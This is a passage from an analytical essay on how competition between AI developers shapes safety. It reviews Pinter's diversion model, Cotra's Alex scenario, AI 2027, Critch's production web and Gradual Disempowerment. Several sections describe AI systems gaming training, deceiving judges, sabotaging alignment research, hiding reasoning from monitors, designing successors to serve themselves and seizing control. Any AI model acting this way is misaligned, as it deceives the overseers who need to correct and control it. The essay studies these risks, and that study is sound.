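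The common loss works in the opposite direction. It reduces firms' profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher chance of loss makes useful work less attractive and increases diversion. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can have more than one equilibrium. In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents might divert about 3% of their capacity, with about a 14% chance of the loss, or about 87%, with about a 99% chance. Each outcome sustains itself because agents have good reason to work when they expect little diversion but not when they expect a lot.

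The bad outcome is impossible if the common loss is small enough or not very sensitive to diversion. Pinter asked four language models to estimate realistic values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome, in which agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, and the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' answers. In some of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a loss is as high as 83%.

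Even when there is only one possible outcome, firms can install too much AI. An owner counts the profits from extra capacity but ignores its effects on wages and on the risk to other firms. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but about 0.86 would be best for people overall. With two industries, firms can instead install too little, because expansion in one industry can make the other's product more valuable and draw the other's AI back to useful work.

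The discipline also depends on the AI's aims. An agent that did not care about its firm's profits would not respond to lower wages. Pinter's agent is fairly mildly misaligned, since it shares its owner's aim but also has another. His model therefore applies better to an AI that games its tests than to one that conceals its aims to take control.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. They buy some because diverted capacity costs them profits, but they have no reason to spend more to reduce the risk to other firms. Having every firm buy extra verification doesn't always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. Pinter finds that outcomes improve more reliably when all firms shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

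### What the models leave out

None of these models explains how an AI comes to be misaligned. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts slower progress, but nobody currently knows how to make a very capable AI completely safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate, whatever the firms spend on it, and Pinter takes the AI's unwanted aim as given.

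The models also leave out the difficulty of detecting whether an AI is safe. Armstrong's teams know exactly how likely their own AI is to cause a disaster, and Pinter's owners know what their agents want, although they can't directly control what the agents do. A developer that believed its AI was 90% safe when it was 50% safe would take more risk than these models predict, even without a competitor. The models therefore treat competition in detail but leave out almost everything that makes alignment hard, which is the opposite of the gap that critics see in alignment research.

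These models also treat each company or state as a single decision-maker. They leave out Shlegeris's ten worried employees, as well as regulators and journalists. The values for enmity and capability are not measured, so a result such as a 67% risk is useful for comparing cases within the same model, but not as a forecast.

### Costly and cheap safety measures

The models predict which safety measures developers will adopt. Suppose complete safety would take a developer 12 months, it leads its rival by 3 months, and both companies know this. At maximum enmity, the formula for public capabilities gives a safety level of 3/12, or 25%. If researchers reduced the time needed to 3 months, the developer could achieve complete safety with the same lead. If enmity were half as great, it could achieve complete safety even if that took 6 months, because its rival would be less willing to take risks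 to overtake it.

Measures that take few resources and improve the product, as training on human feedback does, should spread without much outside pressure. A developer with some lead should also be able to adopt measures that take few resources but mainly protect outsiders, though one that is behind and thinks it can still win may skip them. How many resources real techniques take is a separate, empirical question.

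Developers are least likely to adopt costly measures that mainly protect outsiders. One might still do so if it were far ahead or cared little about losing. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that in a close race, companies will hold back only if both think disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits and, unless the danger is very high, each expects the other to slow down too.

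## Takeover scenarios in which a race leaves no time

Game-theoretic models of AI races don't explain how an AI becomes misaligned. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in detail how ordinary training could produce an AI that seizes power. But she assumed, rather than explained, that the company training the AI is in a hurry. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a similar account of misalignment but makes the race part of the story.

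### Cotra's company and its AI

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single AI, Alex, to do scientific research using a computer. She calls the training method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then sets it a wide range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and trains it to earn more reward, which is based on human judgements and automatic scores. Cotra chose this method because companies already used every part of it, so one could try it on a larger scale without inventing anything fundamentally new.

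She makes three assumptions:

- **Racing forward:** Magma builds the most powerful AI it can, and doesn't pause before its AI could defeat all of humanity.
- **The method scales far:** larger models trained this way on harder tasks can eventually do frontier science by themselves.
- **Naive safety effort:** Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

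If all three hold, Cotra argues, a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not. It happens in five steps:

1. Alex becomes good at making creative plans in unfamiliar situations, because Magma wants an AI that can do this.
2. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and learns what its human judges look for and where they go wrong.
3. Alex learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which sometimes means deceiving the judges. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she suggests, Alex would have earned more by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by reporting it.
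4. Magma deploys hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex or more. They speed up research so much that people can't follow it, and have to judge Alex by crude signs such as rising profits.
5. Seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards. It would also serve almost any other aim that Alex might have picked up in training.

The obvious precautions change what Alex has to do to earn reward, but don't remove the incentive to deceive. If Magma hires more thoughtful judges, Alex learns to manipulate them. If Magma punishes a premature attempt to seize power, Alex learns to wait until an attempt would succeed.

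In this threat model, Cotra assumes racing and naive safety to find out what would happen without special precautions, "not because I believe they are true." No rival of Magma does anything in the story, and Cotra doesn't explain why Magma is in a hurry. She does expect that if enormously powerful AI is possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She leaves her reasons outside the scope of the essay.

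One part of her argument does concern the market. Magma's everyday precautions remove the faults that would make Alex hard to sell, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code, but not the risk of takeover, which gives customers nothing to complain about until it happens. A company that sincerely cares about safety in general could therefore release Alex and believe it was acting responsibly.

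### What a careful developer would change

Haste matters very little in the first three steps. Alex learns to deceive because its judges make mistakes and its reward depends on their judgement. A monopolist that used the same method would give its AI the same incentive. Cotra thinks removing every situation in which deception earns more reward than honesty would take very clever training, extraordinary caution or both. Even then, the two would earn equal reward, so training might still produce either.

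Haste matters much more in the last two steps. If Magma stopped before its AI could defeat humanity, or deployed only a few copies and supervised them closely, it might have a deceptive AI but avoid a takeover. It could also use the time to look for a better training method.

In a follow-up, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Cotra's manager, Holden Karnofsky (2022), assumes that Magma takes the danger seriously and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. Magma could use the time to examine what happens inside its AIs, search for situations in which they misbehave, and have them check one another's work. It could also rely on weaker AIs that plan only a few steps ahead. Karnofsky doesn't think any of this clearly works, but he concludes that the risk is "serious but not inevitable". The uncertainties he considers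 most important include how cautious the main developers are, whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, and how well AIs can police each other.

Cotra's explanation of how an AI learns to deceive therefore mostly holds even if the developer is slow and careful. But her conclusion that a takeover is likely depends on Magma pressing ahead with an AI it can't check.

Karnofsky also considers Magma's rivals. Magma's AI may take over if it is deployed, but if Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy one instead. He therefore wants Magma to spend part of its time protecting the world from other developers' AI, for example by sharing alignment methods with competitors and giving governments tools to detect dangerous systems. His later *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* again gives Magma a lead of six months to two years. This lead is an assumption, as Cotra's haste is, and it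 is long compared with the two months in *AI 2027*.

### The committee's decision in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its state-backed Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed and making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. DeepCent is two months behind. It has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, but Chinese spies stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models in February.

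Agent-4 becomes misaligned in roughly the way Cotra described, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use her phrase "playing the training game" for its predecessor, Agent-3. Training mostly rewards the AI for succeeding at difficult tasks. Where researchers can't check the answers, training rewards an AI that only seems honest as much as one that is honest.

In March 2027, to improve performance, OpenBrain lets its AIs reason in long strings of numbers instead of written English. The numbers carry far more information, but people can't read them. According to *AI 2027*, misalignment would be much easier to spot if the AIs still reasoned mostly in English, and the story would be more optimistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues also blame the failure to align Agent-4 partly on managers who were unwilling to give up performance for safety. In this threat model, the race to build better AI therefore affects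 events well before anyone has to decide what to do about Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find three signs of trouble:

- Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.
- Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. However, the probes also raise false alarms.
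- Experiments on deliberately misaligned AIs show that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or remove scheming.

None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, but the safety team wants to stop using it and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent replacement. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. Opponents of a pause tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead, unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive suggests some extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

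Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings from this point. In both, the committee has the same evidence and splits 6–4, but in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Stays in use after quick fixes | Loses its shared memory, and is later shut down |
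| Alignment experts | About ten, whose warnings the company ignores | Several dozen more join from outside |
| How the next AI reasons | In a form people can't read | In English |
| Lead over DeepCent | Grows to three months | Gone by December 2027 |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control, but a small group holds enormous power |

In the race ending, OpenBrain changes the document that sets out how its AI should behave and does a little retraining. The warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain leaves most of its monitoring to an obsolete model, since Agent-5 is cheaper to run than the stronger models that might have understood Agent-5.

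In AI 2027, China offers large concessions in return for a pause when DeepCent falls three months behind. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" About a month earlier, their reason for not stopping was that they might lose. A longer lead improves safety only if the developer is willing to use it to slow down.

In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers question isolated copies about their work, and the copies contradict one another, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English that people can read, so it can't plot without being noticed.

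The alignment tax is large, since Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times as fast, whereas Agent-4 could make it 70 times as fast. OpenBrain loses its lead and recovers only because the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The safe ending therefore depends on the government reorganising the industry, as well as on a committee willing to slow down.

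DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It looks for a quick alignment method that barely affects performance and chooses one that seems workable to everyone present, but the method fails.

The two endings illustrate how a decision about speed could matter more than the technical evidence, but they don't show that it would, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario so that Agent-4 is misaligned and a few months are enough to find a solution. They wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would be most likely to leave people in control instead, and they don't recommend it as a plan. The vote also matters only if Agent-4, which already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, can't influence the committee, as Agent-5 easily does in November.

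In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also solves alignment much faster than Kokotajlo now thinks likely. It has an aligned model by January 2028, about three months after the vote, and superintelligence by April. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that aligning superintelligence would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. If so, a vote to slow down would not be enough without some way to stop DeepCent from catching up. This is why his team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, relies on an agreement between the United States and China.

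### Which dates have changed

*AI 2027* has AI overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent in December. Its authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the programming milestone, but some expected it later, including Eli Lifland, whose median was 2030.

They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 they made their median for the programming milestone a year and a half later. In early 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to the earlier date of mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it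 would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months later than the scenario's programming milestone. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the scenario.

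The scenario's assumptions about industry matter more to the committee's decision than its dates do. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the August update found no sign that this had happened. It put the best Chinese models about four months behind on a general measure of capability and suggested the true gap was larger.

Competition among American developers looks closer than the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only a month behind. With a one-month lead, the committee would have even less time to investigate Agent-4. But the American government could order all three companies to slow down together, while it can't order DeepCent to do so.

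### If alignment turns out to be easy

Dickens, who criticised DeepMind's plan as a chain of conditions, argues that a rushed developer could cause human extinction even if alignment were easy. His *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026) takes its title from a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which the steam engine marks the easy end of the range of difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that developers can meet the challenge if they only need to train away easily detected bad behaviour.

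Dickens replies with the story of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam engines pumped water and needed no brakes. Cugnot built his vehicle without them and is said to have crashed it into a wall. The missing brakes were easy to add afterwards, but a developer that makes a comparable mistake with superintelligence may not get another attempt.

Dickens describes two ways this could happen. In one, a developer aligns an AI slightly too weak to be dangerous, then builds a superintelligence on which the same techniques fail. A little more work would fix the techniques, but the AI hides the problem and escapes first. In the other, the leading developer knows how to align superintelligence but skips the time-consuming work, either because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. Dickens thinks a sufficiently careful company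 could avoid this, but says no frontier company has credibly shown it would do the right thing.

Several readers objected that Dickens had changed the meaning of "easy", because alignment is hard if techniques that work on one model fail on the next and nobody can tell. Another reader said that Dickens had shown only that new problems could appear with each model, not that they were likely to. These are good objections to the scenario in which techniques fail, but they don't affect the one in which a developer skips a solution it already has.

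However, Dickens doesn't say how probable that is, and the probability depends on the size of the alignment tax. He gives a figure only for the most favourable case, in which alignment is easy and techniques for weaker AI also work on superintelligence. In that case he puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%, which he calls an off-the-cuff estimate.

### Whether technical work comes first

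A technical researcher could draw the opposite lesson from these scenarios. Alex would learn to deceive its developer even if that developer had no competitors, and Agent-4 is already misaligned when the committee meets. If nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, it will take over however many competitors its developer has, and a slower race only postpones this. On this view, technical work comes first, and industry structure matters only once there is a solution to adopt.

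One reply, from Kokotajlo's interview, is that technical work itself takes time. A misaligned AI may hide its faults, so researchers can't count on quickly finding and correcting them. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. He also expects a safety tax, just as a manufacturer can't make a car safe without spending something on seat belts. He thinks building an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed is probably impossible.

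In the comments on *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay, one person estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Another doubted that anyone could model such a period with much confidence, and asked whether working toward a pause would do more good. The estimate is one person's guess, but it would be surprising if three years of such work made no difference.

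A pause achieves little if nobody uses it to find a solution, as the objection says. But that doesn't mean technical work should come first, because competition affects how much of that work gets done and whether developers use the results. OpenBrain's researchers needed a majority on the committee before they could question Agent-4 properly, and the questioning gave them the proof they had lacked. In Dickens's second story, everyone dies even though the technical work is finished.

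### Which fixes developers would apply

Cotra's argument implies that developers will fix the faults that customers and staff can see. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize power, she assumes it will choose the easiest remedy, punishing the behaviour and carrying on. She doesn't predict that every real company would do this, but she warns that the evidence may stay ambiguous, that developers will face strong pressure to interpret it optimistically, and that if companies race, the least cautious will set the pace.

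*AI 2027* predicts more specifically that developers will adopt fixes on their own if these barely set them back in the race, but will adopt more burdensome ones only under outside pressure. In the scenario, the fix that works best is having AIs reason in readable English, which was already standard in 2025. OpenBrain abandons it for better performance and returns to it only after a leak, a public outcry and a close vote on a committee that includes government officials. DeepCent, which has no lead to give up, settles for a method that barely slows it down.

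Dickens warns that even the leading developer might skip a working fix that takes too long, though he doesn't predict this. If a company voluntarily kept an expensive safeguard through a close race, that would be evidence against the prediction in *AI 2027*, but it would not refute Cotra, who only asked what would happen if no company did so.

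## Scenarios in which competition itself causes the loss of control

In *AI 2027* and in Cotra's story of Alex, people lose control because an AI sets out to take it. Other researchers describe a loss of control that no AI has to plan. Companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because their rivals are doing so, until people can't take the decisions back. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan would class this as a structural risk, a category it leaves out.

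### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that eventually no longer needs people. The story begins when several technology firms sell software that studies a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions.

| Step | Why it seems sensible at the time | What people lose |
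|---|---|---|
| Managers let the software run their staff | Companies that don't use it fall behind | Everyday control of companies |
| Automated companies trade mostly with one another | They close deals faster than companies run by people | A part in most business decisions |
| They replace nearly all their workers | Machines are faster and cheaper, and the workers get generous retirement packages | Bargaining power as employees |
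| They stop using banks and pay in digital currencies | Banks are too slow | The records that auditors rely on |
| Courts and regulators don't stop them | Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to show that consumers have suffered | Time to intervene |

By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not acting in humanity's interest, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing, using up or destroying the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

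A manager who rejects the software at the start keeps control of the company, but it loses business and the rest of the economy automates anyway. Critch makes this point by changing the details of the story while keeping the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

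Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little while every company remains under competitive pressure. Critch therefore wants people to reduce that pressure as well as give AI systems better aims.

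Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the charge that safety researchers neglect competition in his post. He worried that hardly anyone who thought technically about existential risk from AI also thought technically about group processes like this one.

The story assumes that companies will quickly make whatever change is most efficient. One LessWrong reviewer, who considered the post among the most important on AI risk, found this unconvincing because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Such delays would give governments more time to act, though they wouldn't remove the pressure to automate.

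### Whether aligned assistants would prevent it

Paul Christiano, who popularised the idea of the alignment tax, replied in the comments that the AI systems in Critch's story are simply misaligned. He agreed that a company with aligned AI would automate everything and produce as efficiently as it could, but argued that it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories. He added that an aligned automated chief executive would tell the board what was happening.

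Critch answered with an example of how a board might lose control of such an executive. At first the directors meet with it regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the directors tell the executive to act without meeting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to agree on this, partly because of antitrust law.

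Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls add up, pointing out that 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1. The comparison works only if errors compound uncorrected, which he expects once the meetings stop.

Christiano thought this executive was a central example of misalignment. It keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want, and eventually they can't get their property back. The purpose of alignment research is to prevent this.

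They also disagreed about how much a company gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is only about 31%, which makes his point stronger.

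Critch replied that the advantage could matter early on. A business culture focused only on growth might develop in one country and make it more productive, and rival countries would copy it. Each change would be too small to alarm their leaders. He expected the growth-minded parts of rival societies to cooperate with one another better than the societies as a whole did. Christiano asked for a concrete case, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he didn't explain why companies serving human owners couldn't make the same deal.

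Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, added that governments would step in. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion, so he thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown. He also expected aligned AI advisers to tell those governments' leaders that they were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity went extinct, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system. By 2024 he put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%.

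Another commenter suggested that the dispute depends on how hard it is to check and correct an AI. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI starts out nearly aligned and the problem is that companies can't spare even that much time. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the problem is mainly technical. In either case, this extra work is an alignment tax. Christiano wants to reduce the work, and Critch wants companies to agree that they will all do it.

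### Why societies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems also serve people because they need people to function. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

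Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their power as consumers. Companies then have more reason to produce what other automated businesses need, such as computing facilities, and may outbid people for land and energy.

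States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies and had automated police and armed forces would be in a similar position. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

Until now, culture has needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limited the harm it could do. AI systems can produce and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could outlast the communities it damaged. They can also test many versions of a message and find the most persuasive one faster than people learn to resist it.

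Kulveit and colleagues think problems in the economy, culture and the state may worsen one another, although we might expect each system to correct the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They can still vote, but AI increasingly produces the news and entertainment that shape their opinions. If the state regulates that material to protect them, it gains power over what voters believe.

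All of this could happen without an AI seeking power or disobeying its instructions. In a mild outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In a severe one, they can't afford basic necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* describes a similar "erosion of control", in which companies replace human managers because keeping them would put the companies at an immediate economic disadvantage.

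### A firm that keeps its staff

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't, but they don't calculate how large the disadvantage would be. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formally models a related decision: how many workers a firm should replace with AI.

Suppose two firms share a market. A worker costs $100 a day and an AI that does the same job costs $30, so automating the job saves $70. A laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost income, which leaves them $70 a day poorer. They would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35 a day in sales. The two firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates the job loses only $17.50.

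Suppose the daily cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from $0 for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. The firms would earn the most together if each automated 35% of its jobs, but a firm that counts only its own share of the lost sales will automate 52.5%. The table shows how much a firm's daily profit per original job rises, compared with what it would be if neither firm automated.

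| | Rival automates 35% | Rival automates 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | $6.13 | $3.06 |
| **Firm automates 52.5%** | $7.66 | $4.59 |

The firm earns more by automating 52.5% of its jobs, whatever its rival does. If both firms do so, each gains $4.59, compared with $6.13 if both hold back. With very many firms, each would automate 70% of its jobs, twice the level that is best for them all.

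Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms automate too much even when they can see the result coming, because each still gains by automating more. A voluntary agreement fails for the same reason. Better AI increases the excess automation, and a universal basic income doesn't change the incentive to automate. The effective remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that automating it imposes on other firms, which is $17.50 in this example.

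This supports the general claim that competition can lead to a result nobody wants, even when nobody is mistaken. But the harm in the model is lost sales rather than lost control, and a firm that holds back earns less but stays in business. The remedy also depends on a government willing to impose the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep serving citizens whose work they no longer need.

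The process may begin before work is fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

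### Warnings, regulation and missing numbers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. Even without wages, some people will own capital, and AI can invest it for them. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

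Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge might end up approving whatever it did. He compared them to the British king, because officials do many things in the king's name that the king doesn't decide. If the AI served the president personally instead, the country would be moving towards dictatorship. A commenter objected that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion, and that Charles I was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

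Davidson also asked why leaders wouldn't notice the change and correct the AI's aims. Another of the paper's authors answered that some might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI does as it pleases. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

A warning also helps only if people can still act on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel (2026)* formally models one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment by comparing what the person could have achieved alone with what they can expect after dealing with the adviser, judged by their original goals. Under the model's assumptions, the person can secure less through their own choices as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change. The model does not include competing firms.

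Davidson then made the best case he could for the scenario. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that approves of what they are doing, and frank AI makes the companies look bad, so the companies gradually stop selling frank AI and nobody hears the warning. He found this case more persuasive than he had expected, but he still doubted that honest AI would do so badly in the market, since companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want it.

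He has a good objection to the claim that everyone will lose control, but most people can take little comfort from it, because he accepts that the same pressures could leave a few owners and officials with nearly all the power.

States could also regulate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing revenue from AI. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more value it sacrifices, and countries that reject the rules may become the richest. Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few states and companies are in the lead and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it appears, but this problem is the loss of power by voters and governments,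 who may no longer have enough power to respond by then.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as political movements against AI. He expects reversals and sudden breaks because societies interpret new technology and fight over it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain how AI could suppress it. Jedlička is right that they give resistance too small a role, although he doesn't show that it would succeed.

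The lack of numbers is harder to answer. Davidson complained that the paper never shows how strong competition would be compared with the forces against it, which include people's wealth, their formal authority and aligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. The models of layoffs and of advice each cover one part of the argument, and neither includes the feedback between economy, state and culture that is supposed to make the process irreversible.

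### Alignment that sells

These scenarios imply that companies will readily align AI with its operators. Critch expects technology companies to keep working on this because few customers would buy AI that didn't do what its operators wanted. He thinks they will release a system once it is reliable enough to give its operator an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for humanity when every company uses one. Alignment to the operator would therefore spread without preventing the harm. Checks that slow the operator down, such as the board's meetings with its automated executive, would disappear unless companies agreed to keep them or the law required them.

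Christiano doubts that the market will produce AI systems that are aligned even with their operators. He pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to make their systems do what they want and fail. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expressed a similar view in reply to Davidson, predicting that the alignment tax will be large and that competition will stop companies from using solutions that exist.

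If Christiano is right, owners will fail to get what they want from their AI as their companies automate, and better alignment techniques will fix the problem. If Critch is right, owners will be satisfied with each decision their AI makes, and will keep removing people from the process because their competitors have done the same.

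## Safety techniques developers adopted and what they cost

Several years before he disagreed with Critch about whether aligned AI would prevent a gradual loss of control, Christiano wrote in *Desiderata for AI alignment* that he was most interested in algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable. A competitive algorithm, roughly, produces AI that is about as cheap and useful as AI built without regard to safety. He thought most research programmes were very unlikely to meet these requirements.

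Christiano has also said that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. He gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up whatever they don't understand. A developer without rivals could refuse much more often.

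### Competitiveness as a test

Evan Hubinger made competitiveness one of the standards for judging a research proposal. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed every proposal on four points. Two concern alignment: whether people would be happy with an AI that pursued the objective they train it on, and whether training really produces an AI that pursues it. The other two concern industry:

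- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a "reasonable lead" afford to use the method without throwing that lead away?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the resulting AI do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

One of the eleven proposals is a form of imitative amplification. A person answers questions with an AI's help, the AI learns to imitate their joint answers, and the process repeats with the improved AI. From time to time, a person assisted by an earlier version inspects the AI for signs of deception. Hubinger thought this could be competitive for intellectual work but probably not for tasks that need fine motor control. Training would be uncompetitive if the AI was never transparent enough to pass inspection. The AI's performance would be uncompetitive if hard problems need flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by splitting a problem into smaller questions.

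Hubinger explained that doing nothing is also a safe proposal, in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world no better off. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps both tests under slightly different names and rejects any proposal that other AI systems would easily outcompete.

These works are good evidence against the claim that technical researchers forget about competition. But Hubinger treats industry as a premise, and the premise is vague because he doesn't say how long a reasonable lead is. He also sets aside proposals for worldwide coordination, which might have given a developer more time.

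### Three reasons for not using a technique

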